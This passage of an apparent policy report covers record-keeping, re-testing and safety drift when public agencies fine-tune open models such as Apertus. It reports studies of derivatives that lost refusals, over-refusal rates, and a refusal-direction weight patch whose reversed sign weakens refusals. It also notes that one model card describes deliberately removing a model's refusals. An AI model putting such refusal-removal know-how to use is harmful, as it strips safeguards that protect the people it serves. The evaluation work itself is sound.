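In the following example, a fictional migration office translates letters with an adapter on Apertus. Version 1.2 of its model, used in the earlier worked comparison, failed the 1,000-prompt safety test. The contractor then trained version 1.3 with a lower learning rate and some examples of refusals. Only the base model's name is real, and the hashes are shortened.

| Part | Entry for version 1.3 |
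|---|---|
| Base model | swiss-ai/Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509, commit 4c1e… |
| Adapter | Two files, weights 9f2a… and configuration 03bd… |
| Training data | letters-8, 41,200 translated passages and 500 refusals, hash e610… |
| Training settings | LoRA with 16 columns, scaling factor 2, learning rate 0.00005, 2 epochs, seed 7 |
| Chat template | Unchanged from the base model, hash 5a77… |
| Compression | None |
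| System prompt | Prompt 11, hash c2f8… |
| Serving software | Software package 77d0…, temperature 0, at most 4,000 tokens per answer |
| Output filter | None; the publisher had not released one |
| Replaces | Version 1.2, rejected October 9, 2026 |

The package is a single file containing the serving program and all its dependencies, so one hash identifies every version. The temperature differs from the 0.8 that the Apertus team recommends on its model card, so the office ran the base model itself as a baseline.

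The second part of the record links each result to that exact model.

| | Harmful requests | Accounts of torture or threats | Ukrainian to Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | safety-4, 2,750 prompts, hash 18ce… | refusals-2, 400 statements, hash a94b… | uk-it-3, 200 letters, hash 6d05… |
| Judge | Llama Guard, commit b71e…; people read all 90 changed verdicts | Two staff translators | Two staff translators |
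| Settings | As in the first table, one answer per prompt | Same | Same |
| Date | November 3, 2026 | November 4, 2026 | November 6, 2026 |
| Tester | Cantonal computer center | Cantonal computer center | Migration office |
| Base model | 55 failures | 9 refusals | 168 acceptable |
| Version 1.3 | 53 failures | 5 refusals | 173 acceptable |
| Limit, set in September | Worsening of less than 1 point | At most 8 refusals | At least 180 acceptable |
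| Result | Passed | Passed | Failed |

On the safety test, 44 failures were new and 46 old ones had disappeared. The formula from the worked comparison gives a change of −0.07 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.75 to 0.60. The whole interval is below the limit of 1 point, so the model passes.

The Ukrainian translations improved but still did not meet their limit. The last line of the record shows that on November 12 the head of the office approved version 1.3 for every language direction except Ukrainian to Italian, which human translators continue to handle.

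The office also keeps every prompt, answer and verdict in a separate file and stores that file's hash in the record. If it later switches to a better judge, it can regrade the old answers without rerunning either model. If it changes the system prompt, it has to repeat the tests, because the three results no longer describe the tool even though the weights are the same. It also has to create a new record for each new version of the adapter.

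The office can put the finished record in the same folder as the adapter before signing both. A single signature then covers them, so nobody can attach the results to other weights without invalidating the signature.

### What governments ask agencies to record

Australia's rules come closest to such a record. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard has a separate statement on version control, which requires agencies to apply version management to the whole development process and adds three recommended criteria. The explanatory notes list the model, training data, training algorithm and settings, along with dates, authorship, licenses, changes since the last version and approvals by accountable officials.

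The recommended criteria are to mark which models and data are in production, keep enough information to restore an earlier state, and write a commit hash into the audit log. If somebody appeals a decision or takes it to court, officials should then be able to establish which version of each part was in use when the decision was made.

A separate required criterion covers model versions, and its notes add the versions of the tools used to build the model. The notes to a recommended criterion suggest a central model registry. None of these includes a specific field for the base model or its exact version, though a sensible agency would treat both as part of the model's history. The statement also exempts third-party software products already under other controls. An agency might argue that this exemption covers a downloaded base model, but its record would then describe an adapter without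 identifying the model it belongs to.

The version-control statement also does not require a re-test after a modification. The closest requirement covers deployment, when an agency must apply readiness checks and change management. According to the notes, these typically include tests of the entire system and a written reason for each update. An agency that follows these practices would have a place to record any re-test it runs.

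The US federal inventory is much less specific. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required agencies to submit a list of their AI uses by December 22, 2025, and to publish the releasable part by January 28, 2026. It exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Agencies must fill in up to 32 fields for each use, depending on how risky and how far along it is.

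None of the 32 fields is for the base model, its version or a re-test after a change. One free-text field is for describing the data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model, so a reader might learn from it that the model was fine-tuned. Another field records whether the agency bought or built the system, and the vendor's name. For a model like Ticino's, the vendor would be Artificialy, and Apertus might not appear.

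For high-impact uses in full operation, agencies also have to report whether they did pre-deployment testing. The question is multiple choice, with no room for the date, result or version tested. An agency that tested the base model, deployed it and fine-tuned it a year later could truthfully keep the same answer.

OMB counts uses of AI rather than models, so a translation tool keeps its entry and identification number even when the agency replaces the model's weights. If five offices use the same fine-tuned model, they may file five entries with nothing to connect them. A reader who learns that one office found a fault could not tell from the entries that the other four use the same model. OMB could fix most of this by adding fields for the base model, the version in use and the date that version was last tested.

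## What public repositories show about fine-tuned models

Public repositories hold many fine-tuned models but little information about how fine-tuning changed them. In one sample of about 1,300 model cards, one in nine mentioned safety. When researchers tested some of these models, general ability had usually fallen, while safety had improved in some cases and worsened in others.

Other public bodies have published few derivatives of government base models. Most known public derivatives are compressed copies and experiments by individuals. Ticino's translation model, the most relevant derivative, has no known public copy.

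### Testing other people's fine-tuned models

Most research on drift uses models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology instead tested models that other people uploaded to Hugging Face.

They started in January 2026 with four popular base models of one to two billion weights: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and a small DeepSeek model. They used Hugging Face's lineage tags to find 2,688 derivatives, kept the 1,298 whose cards contained certain words about fine-tuning and safety, and had a language model answer four yes/no questions about each card. They did the same for two larger base models. The table shows how many of the remaining cards documented each point.

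| The card documents | Four small bases (1,298 cards) | Llama-3.1-8B (2,322 cards) | Qwen3.5-27B (114 cards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 82% | 81% | 89% |
| The training method | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| The training dataset | 28% | 35% | 50% |
| Safety aims or measures | 11% | 14% | 11% |

Only 65 of the small models' cards documented all four points. The safety figure also overstates how many models were tested, because a "yes" doesn't require a test. For example, one card's description of how the developer deliberately removed the model's refusals counted as a safety note.

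Han and Takahashi then picked 14 small models by hand, mostly from the better-documented cards, including the two aligned originals as the reference. They ran 15 benchmarks, had three language models judge the answers by majority vote, and converted the results to scores from 0 to 100. They also tested four derivatives of each larger model. The table shows the average change from the aligned original, in points. A minus sign always means a worse result.

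| Behavior | Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | Qwen3-1.7B (4) | Llama-3.1-8B (4) | Qwen3.5-27B (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 | +1.4 | −2.3 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 | −8.4 | +0.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 | −3.8 | −3.5 |
| General ability | −9.5 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −8.5 |

General ability fell in all four families, but safety did not fall uniformly. A small Qwen model trained to call software tools gained 18.5 points on refusing harmful requests and lost 29.7 on answering harmless ones. Anyone who tested only its responses to harmful requests would have concluded that the model had improved.

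The Llama-3.2-1B average probably overstates the harm from fine-tuning. One of the eight models is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which is not a fine-tuned version of the aligned model. Two more, a coding model and one called Aegis, seem to have started from the pretrained weights. In the layer that Han and Takahashi compared, both differ from the aligned model by 18.3 percent, the same as the pretrained model, while the other five differ by at most 3.8 percent.

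Without these three models, the average loss on harmful requests shrinks from 4.9 points to 0.9, and the result on cyberattacks becomes a gain of 5.6 points. General ability still falls by 7.6 points. A wrong baseline can therefore account for most of an apparent loss of safety.

Aegis has a safety note on its model card, and its developer trained it on a content-safety dataset, yet it scored 14.2 points below the aligned model on harmful requests. Han and Takahashi conclude that such notes are a poor guide to a model's behavior.

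Small differences in these results deserve little trust. All three judges agreed on only 22 percent of about 276,000 answers, and relying on one judge instead of the majority could reverse the apparent effect of a repair. There were no human ratings to resolve the disagreements. The general ability score is also weak evidence for the smallest models, since even the aligned Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9 out of 100.

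The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Han and Takahashi call their set a documentation-filtered shortlist, so its averages can't be used to estimate how many of the 2,688 derivatives became less safe. Developers who write good model cards may also train more carefully, which would make the set look safer than the derivatives as a whole. But the set deliberately includes models that had their refusals removed or were trained on harmful data, which makes it look less safe. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

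### One patch for a whole family

Han and Takahashi also built a patch that works on any derivative of the same base model without retraining. They give the aligned original a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average its internal signals for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, v, that roughly separates requests to refuse from requests to answer. They then change selected weight matrices, W, by

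ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

The part in brackets is the portion of the matrix's output that lies along v. Adding it back strengthens that portion by a fraction λ, which was 0.2 for the small models in the main version of the patch. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on one older processor. The patch is a small adapter that an agency could attach to a fine-tuned model and later remove.

| Score | Aligned original | Fine-tuned | Patched |
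|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, refusing harmful requests | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, answering harmless requests | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general ability | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

In both families, patched models refuse more harmful requests than the original models did. The patch improves general ability only a little. The Qwen models' main problem was refusing too many harmless requests, and the patch made that slightly worse. A translation office whose model already refuses too many harmless requests should not use the patch.

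The patch raised the average score across all four behaviors by 2.3 and 2.8 points for the two small families. The gain was only 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3.5-27B lost 0.4. Three of the small Llama derivatives also got worse overall. RESTA, an older method that uses the task arithmetic described earlier, matched the patch's average on the small Llama models and left them more willing to answer harmless requests.

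The prompts used to produce the direction were different from the test prompts but came from the same benchmarks, so the patch may be less effective on unfamiliar requests. It could also help an attacker, because reversing its sign weakens refusals. A publisher could prepare a similar patch for Apertus, but each agency would still have to measure the patch's effect on its own model.

### Changes in documentation

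Much larger studies of Hugging Face examine descriptions of models without running the models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models and linked derivatives to their declared parents. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned models. Only two of the fine-tuned models had derivatives of their own.

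Three kinds of information tended to change from parent to child:

- **Licenses:** about 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child pairs had different licenses. The change usually went toward fewer restrictions, for example from Google's Gemma license to Apache 2.0, even where this might break the parent's terms.
- **Languages:** base models often list many languages, and their derivatives one or a few, usually including English.
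- **Model cards:** a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Laufer and colleagues also found that the descriptions of two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent's description. This may be partly because shared software fills in the same template for everyone who uses it.

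None of these changes measures behavioral drift. A derivative whose card lists only English may translate Italian as well as its parent, or may have lost the ability. A developer can also copy the parent's card word for word for a model that refuses requests half as often.

Public copies of Taiwan's TAIDE model have conflicting labels. On Hugging Face, an individual labeled a compressed copy, *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-GGUF*, as English and Apache 2.0. But Qualcomm's *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1* describes the model as tuned on Traditional Chinese, and Quant Factory's *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-GGUF*, another set of compressed copies, keeps TAIDE's own license. The individual's label changed far more than the model did, since compression does not turn a Chinese-language model into an English one.

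The hosting company FriendliAI shows a third party's copy of the 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION version 4.5 with the card for an older model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, so a reader would see the wrong description for those weights.

Gaps in the records make it hard to count derivatives. Bin Adil and Aamir report 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in July 2026 and cite an earlier measurement in which more than 60 percent had no documented parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found named training datasets for only 7.1 percent of 1.9 million models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.82 million models in which 96 percent had at least one important field missing or wrong.

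These figures cover everything on the site, including abandoned experiments that hardly anybody uses. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7 percent of downloads go to models at least two rounds of changes away from the original.

### Derivatives of Apertus, TAIDE and SEA-LION

Swiss AI's *Apertus 8B 2509* (2025), the pretrained model's page, listed eight fine-tuned models, one adapter and six compressed copies on December 7, 2025. Five weeks earlier it had listed four fine-tuned models and one compressed copy. The fine-tuned models presumably include Swiss AI's own *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509*, which names the pretrained model as its base. Lavrovsky's later, higher estimate covers all versions of Apertus.

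Two of the public Apertus derivatives have a visible link to a public body. One is AI Singapore's, and the other, *Apertus-8B-cpt*, comes from an account whose name suggests it belongs to a mathematics group at EPFL. None of the examples found belongs to a ministry, court, city or canton.

Three model cards give an idea of what an agency would learn from a public derivative. They describe a text-only conversion, a compressed copy and an adapter called apertus-flotilla. All three name the parent model but not its exact commit. One compares the derivative with the base model on the derivative's own subject. None reports a safety re-test or compares general benchmark results before and after the change.

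It is less clear which model the one in Hugging Face's *Apertus-no-feedback* was fine-tuned from. The metadata at the top of its card lists the pretrained Apertus 8B as the base, but Hugging Face can't read it because of a typing error and displays a warning. The text below lists a folder on somebody's computer, "Apertus-8B-cpt", instead. Hugging Face's *Apertus-8B-cpt* is itself a fine-tuned version of Apertus, from a similar folder, so the model was probably fine-tuned from that version rather than directly from the pretrained Apertus 8B. The only result near the top of the card is a loss of 0.0877, which measures how well the model predicts text like its training data and doesn't measure refusals.

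Some developers record their training carefully. The model card for Hugging Face's *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509 GSM8k SFT*, a version of Apertus fine-tuned on school math problems, gives the learning rate, number of epochs and random seed. Someone else could nearly repeat the training, but would have to guess which commit of Apertus to start from.

Most public derivatives of TAIDE are compressed copies. Seven accounts each offer at least one, and none of these accounts is identifiable as a government agency's. Two of the copies, both named *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-Q8_0-GGUF*, contain the same version of the model at the same compression, so counting both would overstate how widely TAIDE has been adapted.

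There are also signs of real retraining. In April 2025, one individual's Hugging Face account listed ten models, and the latest had names that combined TAIDE with what look like training dates and settings. Their purpose is unclear from the names.

SEA-LION is unusual because the public program publishes derivatives itself. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection includes models built on Google's Gemma and on Apertus. For its newer Qwen model, AI Singapore names the base but not the commit, and describes the last training stage as distillation and model merging. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, so an agency trying to explain a change in behavior would need details of every model involved, not just the declared base. The model card also leaves safety training to users, so the agency would have no safety result to compare with its own version.

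These examples are too few to support a percentage. A proper count would require opening every model card and looking for a commit and a test result, and nobody seems to have done this for any government model. Even that count would miss private repositories and derivatives with no declared parent model.

### Two changes that a lineage label leaves out

The text-only conversion and the compressed copy involve no new training, but both can behave differently from their parent.

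Apertus 1.5 accepts images and sound as well as text. When it came out, common software couldn't load it, and Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* directed users to the team's own modified versions of two programs. So an individual made a version that works with ordinary tools, *apertus-v1.5-8b-text* on Hugging Face. It removes the image and audio parts, which cuts the model from about 9 billion weights to 8.05 billion, and keeps exact copies of the main text weights.

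The developer lists 11 changes, some of which could affect answers:

- The conversion adds 200 rows of untrained weights for special tokens. The original can't produce these tokens, while the conversion can in principle, though the developer considers this irrelevant in normal use.
- It changes the token that tells some programs when an answer is finished.
- The default instructions still describe a model that can see and hear, so the developer advises users to write their own for work with software tools.

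The developer also acknowledges that nobody ran a full comparison of the two models' outputs. That comparison would give both models the same text and check whether they assign the same scores to every possible next token. The exact copies make a large difference unlikely, but a mistake elsewhere in the conversion could still cause one. An agency that wanted to rely on the publisher's text results should run this comparison first, since it takes much less work than a full re-test.

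The second example, Hugging Face's *Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509-GGUF*, is a 5.1-gigabyte copy of the first Apertus with its weights compressed to about 4 bits each. Its maker also edited two lines of the chat template so that another program could handle tool calls. The card shows the edit in full, which is good practice, but includes no tests of the compressed model.

The template edit probably fixes tool calls without changing ordinary conversation. The compression affects every answer, and OnPrem.ai's tests of Apertus 1.5 showed that compressing a model to 4 bits isn't always harmless.

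The maker also recommends switching off the model's reasoning mode, because when the answer limit is short, the model may use all of it on reasoning and return nothing. A judge in an automated safety test might count these empty answers as refusals, which would make the copy look safer than the original.

Both models are correctly labeled "derived from Apertus", but that label would also be correct for a model with every weight retrained, so an agency also needs the list of changes.

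### Published comparisons with the base model

A few developers publish results for both the original and the fine-tuned model. The most useful small example is Hugging Face's *apertus flotilla*, an adapter for coordinating software agents. Its developer trained it on 399 examples and 51 pairs of better and worse answers. The developer then asked both versions 50 questions about the same material and had another language model grade the answers without being told which version produced them.

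| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base Apertus | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 2.619 |

The developer reported that fine-tuning alone slightly lowered the score. But the experiment was supposed to have four versions, and the card omits the base model with retrieval. Without it, nobody can tell whether the adapter contributed to the high score or whether it came entirely from retrieval. The adapter's stated base is also another user's copy of Apertus, and the comparison doesn't show whether that copy already differed from the publisher's.

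Some comparisons appear only in separate reports. *LSAI Project Report*, on summaries of Swiss court decisions, found that a fully fine-tuned Apertus 8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on measures of overlap with the official summaries. It also found that adapter versions could collapse into repetitive output, while fully fine-tuned versions sometimes invented topics. A registry entry with only the overlap scores would not show either fault. MeditronFO also compared models with their bases, but mainly on medical ability.

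Public models that don't work with language may be easier to compare before and after fine-tuning. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a machine-learning weather model, AIFS. A national weather service that adapts it can run both versions on the same past dates and score the forecasts against measurements from weather stations. The service doesn't need a judge model, and it can check whether adapting AIFS improved forecasts for its own country but made them worse elsewhere.

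Prithvi, NASA and IBM's model for satellite images, is harder to compare before and after fine-tuning. In pretraining it learns to fill in hidden parts of images, so it can't draw a flood map until it is fine-tuned. An agency can compare the finished flood model with one trained from scratch to see whether starting from Prithvi helped, but this doesn't show what Prithvi lost in fine-tuning. An objective score makes both AIFS and Prithvi easier to re-test, but it doesn't require anyone to run the re-test or publish the results.

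### Why silence is not evidence of stability

Public registries are likely to miss the models that agencies depend on most. An agency that trained a model on case files has good reason not to publish the weights, and a contractor may want to keep a model private so it can sell it to other customers. Even the American sharing rule covers only sharing within the federal government.

Outsiders know about Ticino's fine-tuned model because EPFL reported it in a news article. An agency that fine-tuned Apertus without announcing it would leave no trace except, perhaps, a download from Swiss AI's page for the aligned 8B model, which showed 116,417 downloads for one month in 2026. A download count doesn't distinguish a ministry from a student, or one user from an automated system that fetches the same files every night.

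For the models that are public, a card without any mention of drift is weak evidence because so few developers look for it. Suppose that half of all derivatives have become less safe and that 5 percent of developers test for this. Those who find no problem always publish the result, and those who find one publish it half the time. Then 95 percent of the sound models have no published result, and so do 97.5 percent of the worse ones. For a model with no published result, the chance that it has become less safe is

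0.975 / (0.975 + 0.95) ≈ 0.506

or 50.6 percent, against 50 percent before anyone looked at the card. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever testing is rare. An agency that considers building on a public derivative should treat it as untested unless the card links a result to the exact weights on offer.

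## What to do when the base model changes

When a publisher releases a new version of a shared model, an agency that has fine-tuned the old one can keep it, repeat the fine-tuning on the new version (rebasing), or replace it with a different model. Keeping the old model triggers no new tests, but its known faults remain. Rebasing and replacing both call for a full re-test, because a new version can be better on average but worse at something the agency relies on.

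A new version of a base model can be better at some tasks and worse at others. For example, Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, about ten months after Apertus 1.0. People who rated its translations found German to English clearly better and English to Ukrainian worse, so a translation service that includes Ukrainian could not have assumed that the upgrade was an improvement.

Agencies will face this choice often. Martin Jaggi told ti&m that the Apertus team plans two releases a year: an improved version of the existing model in summer 2026 and a completely new model toward the end of the year. An agency that needs three months to re-test a model would spend half of every year testing if it adopted both releases.

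### Apertus 1.0 and 1.5 compared

The table shows results for the two 8B models from Xu and colleagues. The first four rows are human ratings from 0 to 100, and the others are percentages.

| Measure | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 86.9 | 92.5 | Better |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.7 | 82.7 | Worse |
| English to Hindi | 75.5 | 69.5 | Worse |
| German to Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh | 51.8 | 77.1 | Better |
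| Successful attacks on HarmBench | 35.2 | 26.5 | Better |
| Toxic text in several languages | 4.7 | 7.9 | Worse |
| Correct answers to short factual questions | 18.8 | 15.2 | Worse |
| Declining questions about invented things | 27.0 | 87.1 | Better |

Of the 11 translation directions the raters covered, six improved and five got worse. The average rose from 71.1 to 73.0, but only because of Sursilvan, for which the team had added special training. Without Sursilvan, the average falls from 73.1 to 72.6.

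The safety results are mixed too. The new model complies with fewer harmful requests, but it produces toxic text more often when it continues prompts in languages other than English. The rate of toxic text is low in both versions, so the increase matters more for a public chatbot than for an office translation tool.

An agency that relied on automatic scores would have missed the problem with Ukrainian. ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, rose on all three English-to-Ukrainian test sets. On the newest one, it rose from 52.4 to 55.3. It also rose for Hindi, where the human rating fell by six points.

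Automatic scores can also exaggerate a loss. For Serbian in Cyrillic script, ChrF fell from 54.9 to 8.2, most likely because the new model writes Serbian in the Latin alphabet, which shares almost no characters with the Cyrillic reference. Such a translation would still be usable for many Serbian readers, but not for an office that has to issue letters in Cyrillic.

The human ratings also have limits. The raters were bilingual and didn't know which of four models had produced a translation, but the team recruited them from its own members and their professional contacts. The acknowledgments name six participants, so some of the 11 directions may have had only one rater.

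The averages also come without margins of error. Suppose that the difference between two ratings of the same text typically varies by 20 points from one text to the next. With 30 texts, the 95 percent margin would be

1.96 × 20 / √30 ≈ 7.2 points

and the Ukrainian loss of 5 points could be chance. With 100 texts, the margin would be 3.9 points, and the loss would probably be real. The 20 points are an assumption, but the team has published the ratings, so an agency could calculate the actual margin.

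Even a reliable rating would cover only part of what Ticino needs to know. The raters judged translations from English into Ukrainian, while a migration office often needs translations from Ukrainian into Italian. A model can get worse at writing a language and still understand it as well as before. The upgrade seems to change very little for Switzerland's main official languages. On Swiss government texts in German, French, Italian and English, an automatic quality estimate moved by no more than 0.3 points in any direction.

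The ratings also describe the released models, before any local training. Artificialy trained Ticino's version on Ukrainian text, and doing so again might recover the loss. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the company considers Apertus 1.5 significantly better at translation. That is encouraging, because the company knows the task, but it doesn't replace a score in each language.

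An agency that upgraded immediately would have had none of these figures. On the model card, Swiss AI promised benchmark results "in the coming weeks". The technical report includes a measurement from September 16, so it came out at least six weeks after the model.

### A new fault in the model's identity

Apertus 1.5 sometimes names another company as its maker, particularly in languages with little training data. Apertus 1.0 did not do this. Xu and colleagues checked their alignment data and found nothing that names another provider as the model's maker. They suspect the behavior comes from text that other models generated, either on the web or in published reasoning examples.

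This hardly matters when the model only translates letters, but it matters more in a public chatbot, where a resident might ask who runs the service and where their data goes. An agency can state the model's name and operator in the chatbot's standing instructions, then test it by asking about both in every language it supports. A re-test that reuses only last year's prompts would miss the fault, because nobody had a reason to include such questions for 1.0.

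### Why an old adapter may not transfer

An agency might hope to attach its old adapter to the new model and skip the training. But an adapter is a correction to particular weights. If W₀ is a matrix in the old model, the agency tested W₀ + BA. Further training by the publisher has since changed the matrix by some amount, D, so the same adapter now gives

W₀ + D + BA

The agency trained BA to work with W₀, without accounting for D. The matrix also receives different inputs because the earlier layers have changed.

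D is unlikely to be small. The team trained the 8B model on about 4 trillion more tokens, over a quarter of the original amount. It built Apertus 1.5 from the pretrained 1.0 model rather than the aligned version, Apertus-8B-Instruct-2509, and then ran new alignment training. An adapter made for the aligned version therefore corrects a model whose alignment training 1.5 didn't go through.

The vocabulary has also grown from 131,072 to 266,440 entries, with the addition of 131,072 codes for pieces of images, 4,096 for sounds and 200 reserved entries. The disruption for text is limited because the text entries keep their places and the model still produces only text. An adapter confined to the inner layers has matrices of the same shape as before. But if the agency also retrained the table that turns tokens into numbers, its table has only about half as many rows as the new model's.

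An adapter that loads but works badly is more dangerous than one that fails to load. The text layers in 1.5 have different names from those in 1.0, so software may not find where to attach an old adapter. The unofficial text-only conversion on Hugging Face uses the older format, so an old adapter would probably load without an error. Checking only names and shapes doesn't show whether the combination still translates properly.

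Trying the old adapter takes little work, and it may do well, since both versions were trained from the same pretrained model. The agency should still treat the combination as a new model and fully re-test it. The old adapter probably won't fit the completely new model. Jaggi told ti&m that this model will be a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network run for each token. Many of its matrices will therefore have no counterpart in the old model.

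### Keeping, rebasing or replacing

| | Keep | Rebase | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Old faults remain, and improvements pass the agency by | Training, staff feedback and new serving software | Choosing a model and adapting the tool to it |
| Tests | Only the usual monitoring | Full re-test against the new base model and the agency's old version | Full test against the agency's limits and its old version |
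| Way back | None needed | The complete old version | The complete old version |

Keeping the old model is often sensible for a narrow tool that works. Users of Apertus 1.0 complained mostly that it broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages. That gives an agency good reason to upgrade a chatbot but little reason to upgrade a tool that translates one letter at a time. The old model also remains in circulation. Hack Apertus, a series of hackathons that runs until May 2027, lists it alongside 1.5. An agency should still store its own copy of the base weights in case the publisher withdraws them.

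Rebasing costs little in computing but more in staff time. Artificialy can reuse its manual translations for Ticino, but some of the feedback it collected was presumably about mistakes that only the old model makes.

After rebasing, the agency needs to compare the new derivative with the new base model, to see what the local training did, and with the old derivative, to see what staff will notice. Suppose the new base model refuses 20 of 400 harmless statements, the new derivative refuses 18, and the old derivative refused 5. Fine-tuning did not increase refusals, but the tool now refuses more than three times as many statements as before.

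The 1.5 model at first ran only on the team's modified software, so an agency switching to it had to replace the model and the serving software together. If an agency's tests fail after such a switch, it should run the 1.5 model without its own fine-tuning on the same software. If that model also fails, local training is not the only cause.

An agency that is replacing its model can include Apertus 1.5, without any fine-tuning, among the candidates it tests. If the unmodified new model matched Ticino's fine-tuned version in every language the canton needs, the canton could drop its own training, and the publisher's results would again apply to the model the canton runs. This is the cheapest outcome, so an agency should run this test before paying for a rebase.

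All of this is easier if staff can replace the model without changing the rest of the tool. Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* describes such a design for ZüriCityGPT. The company can switch the language model while keeping the same search software and city documents, and it runs a version with an open model alongside the main one.

An agency could use the same arrangement to give both versions the same letters for a few weeks while staff see only the old version's answers. It should record which model ran on each day. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that the main version of ZüriCityGPT switched from one OpenAI model to another on July 31, 2026, a week before Liip's controlled test of Apertus 1.5. Comparing Apertus 1.5 with the main version's answers from mid-July would have meant using the wrong baseline.

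### Returning to the earlier version

To return to the old version, the agency needs every part listed in that version's record. The old adapter is useless without the old base weights, and an 8B model is small enough that the agency has no good reason to delete them.

Before the switch, the agency should decide what would make it go back to the old model, such as one confirmed leak of personal data or a certain number of serious mistranslations in a week. It should also practice switching back once. If the hashes match the old record and nothing else in the tool has changed, the old test results still apply, and a few sample letters are enough to check that everything works.

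If the agency upgraded to fix a leak or a security fault, returning to the old version would bring the problem back. The agency then needs another fallback, such as human translators or an unmodified model it has already tested.

### How corrections reach agencies

A publisher that finds a serious fault has to reach the people who run the model. To download Apertus 1.5 from Hugging Face, users must accept the terms and share their email address and username with Swiss AI. Xu and colleagues intend to use this gated download to send updates. The page for the aligned 1.0 model shows no such step, so the publisher may have no email address for agencies that still run it.

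The list can also miss users of 1.5. The person who accepted the form may be a contractor's engineer who has since left. The text-only conversion has its own form, and accepting that one doesn't register anybody with the original publisher. An agency should therefore download the official model once, registering with a shared mailbox that several people read, even if its contractor supplies the weights it runs.

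Personal data needs a different kind of correction because people can ask the publisher to delete information about them. The output filter promised in the Apertus 1.0 use policy was meant to handle these requests, but according to swiss-ai's model card, there is no filter yet.

The publisher has not issued one for 1.5 either. On the newer card, Swiss AI tells users to download new weights every six months, instead of applying a filter that often as it previously advised. The team will take deletion requests into account when it filters its training data and plans to release new weights at least twice a year.

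This makes privacy corrections much more work for agencies. An agency can add a filter in an afternoon and test it with a list of names. New weights require a rebase and a full re-test, which an agency that follows the advice has to do twice a year.

New weights may not remove the personal data. The team built version 1.5 by continuing to train the 1.0 weights, so personal details that 1.0 had memorized could remain in 1.5. Better filtering keeps such details out of later training but doesn't erase what the model has already learned. The team's precautions against memorization reduce this risk in both versions. Training a model from scratch on the filtered data would be a more convincing correction.

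No one appears to track whether agencies follow the advice, and a download record would not show whether an agency deployed the new weights.

If a filter does appear, a translation office should use it to remove only personal details that are absent from the document it is translating. Someone who has asked for deletion may also write to the office, and a filter that removes their name from every output would damage the translation of their own letter.

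### When to re-test

No regulator has published a list of changes that should trigger a re-test of a fine-tuned language model, so the table below is an inference from the evidence on how such changes affect behavior. A full re-test covers everything the agency tested before first deploying the model. A partial re-test covers the behavior the change is likely to affect, plus a small fixed sample of the other tests.

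| Trigger | Re-test | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New base version | Full | Compare with the new base model and the old derivative |
| New local data, or another training run on the old data | Full | Compare with the same base model and the old derivative |
| Changed system prompt | Partial | Test refusals, over-refusal and the main task |
| Compression to 8 bits | Partial | Compare answers before and after in every language |
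| Compression to 4 bits | Full | Look first for invalid or empty output |
| New serving software | Partial | Run the same prompts at temperature 0; extend the test if answers change |
| Reported incident | Partial at first | Reproduce it on the recorded version; run a full re-test if the cause is unclear or the repair changes the weights |
| Same files on another server with the same software | None | Compare the hashes and check a few answers |
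| New model card, same weights | None | Read it for newly reported faults |

An upgrade can change the system prompt even if nobody at the agency edits it. If a tool supplies no system prompt, the chat template inserts a default one. In Apertus 1.0, the default included the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff date. In 1.5, it includes neither, so a tool that relied on the default for the current date would no longer get it after the upgrade.

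onprem-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B -- FP8* illustrates what an agency gains by compressing a model. The 8-bit copy takes about 11 gigabytes instead of 16, and a 4-bit copy takes about 8. If the 8-bit copy fits on the agency's hardware, saving another three gigabytes is rarely worth a full re-test. Good results for a compressed Apertus don't show that an agency's fine-tuned version will also compress well, because rounding affects different weights differently.

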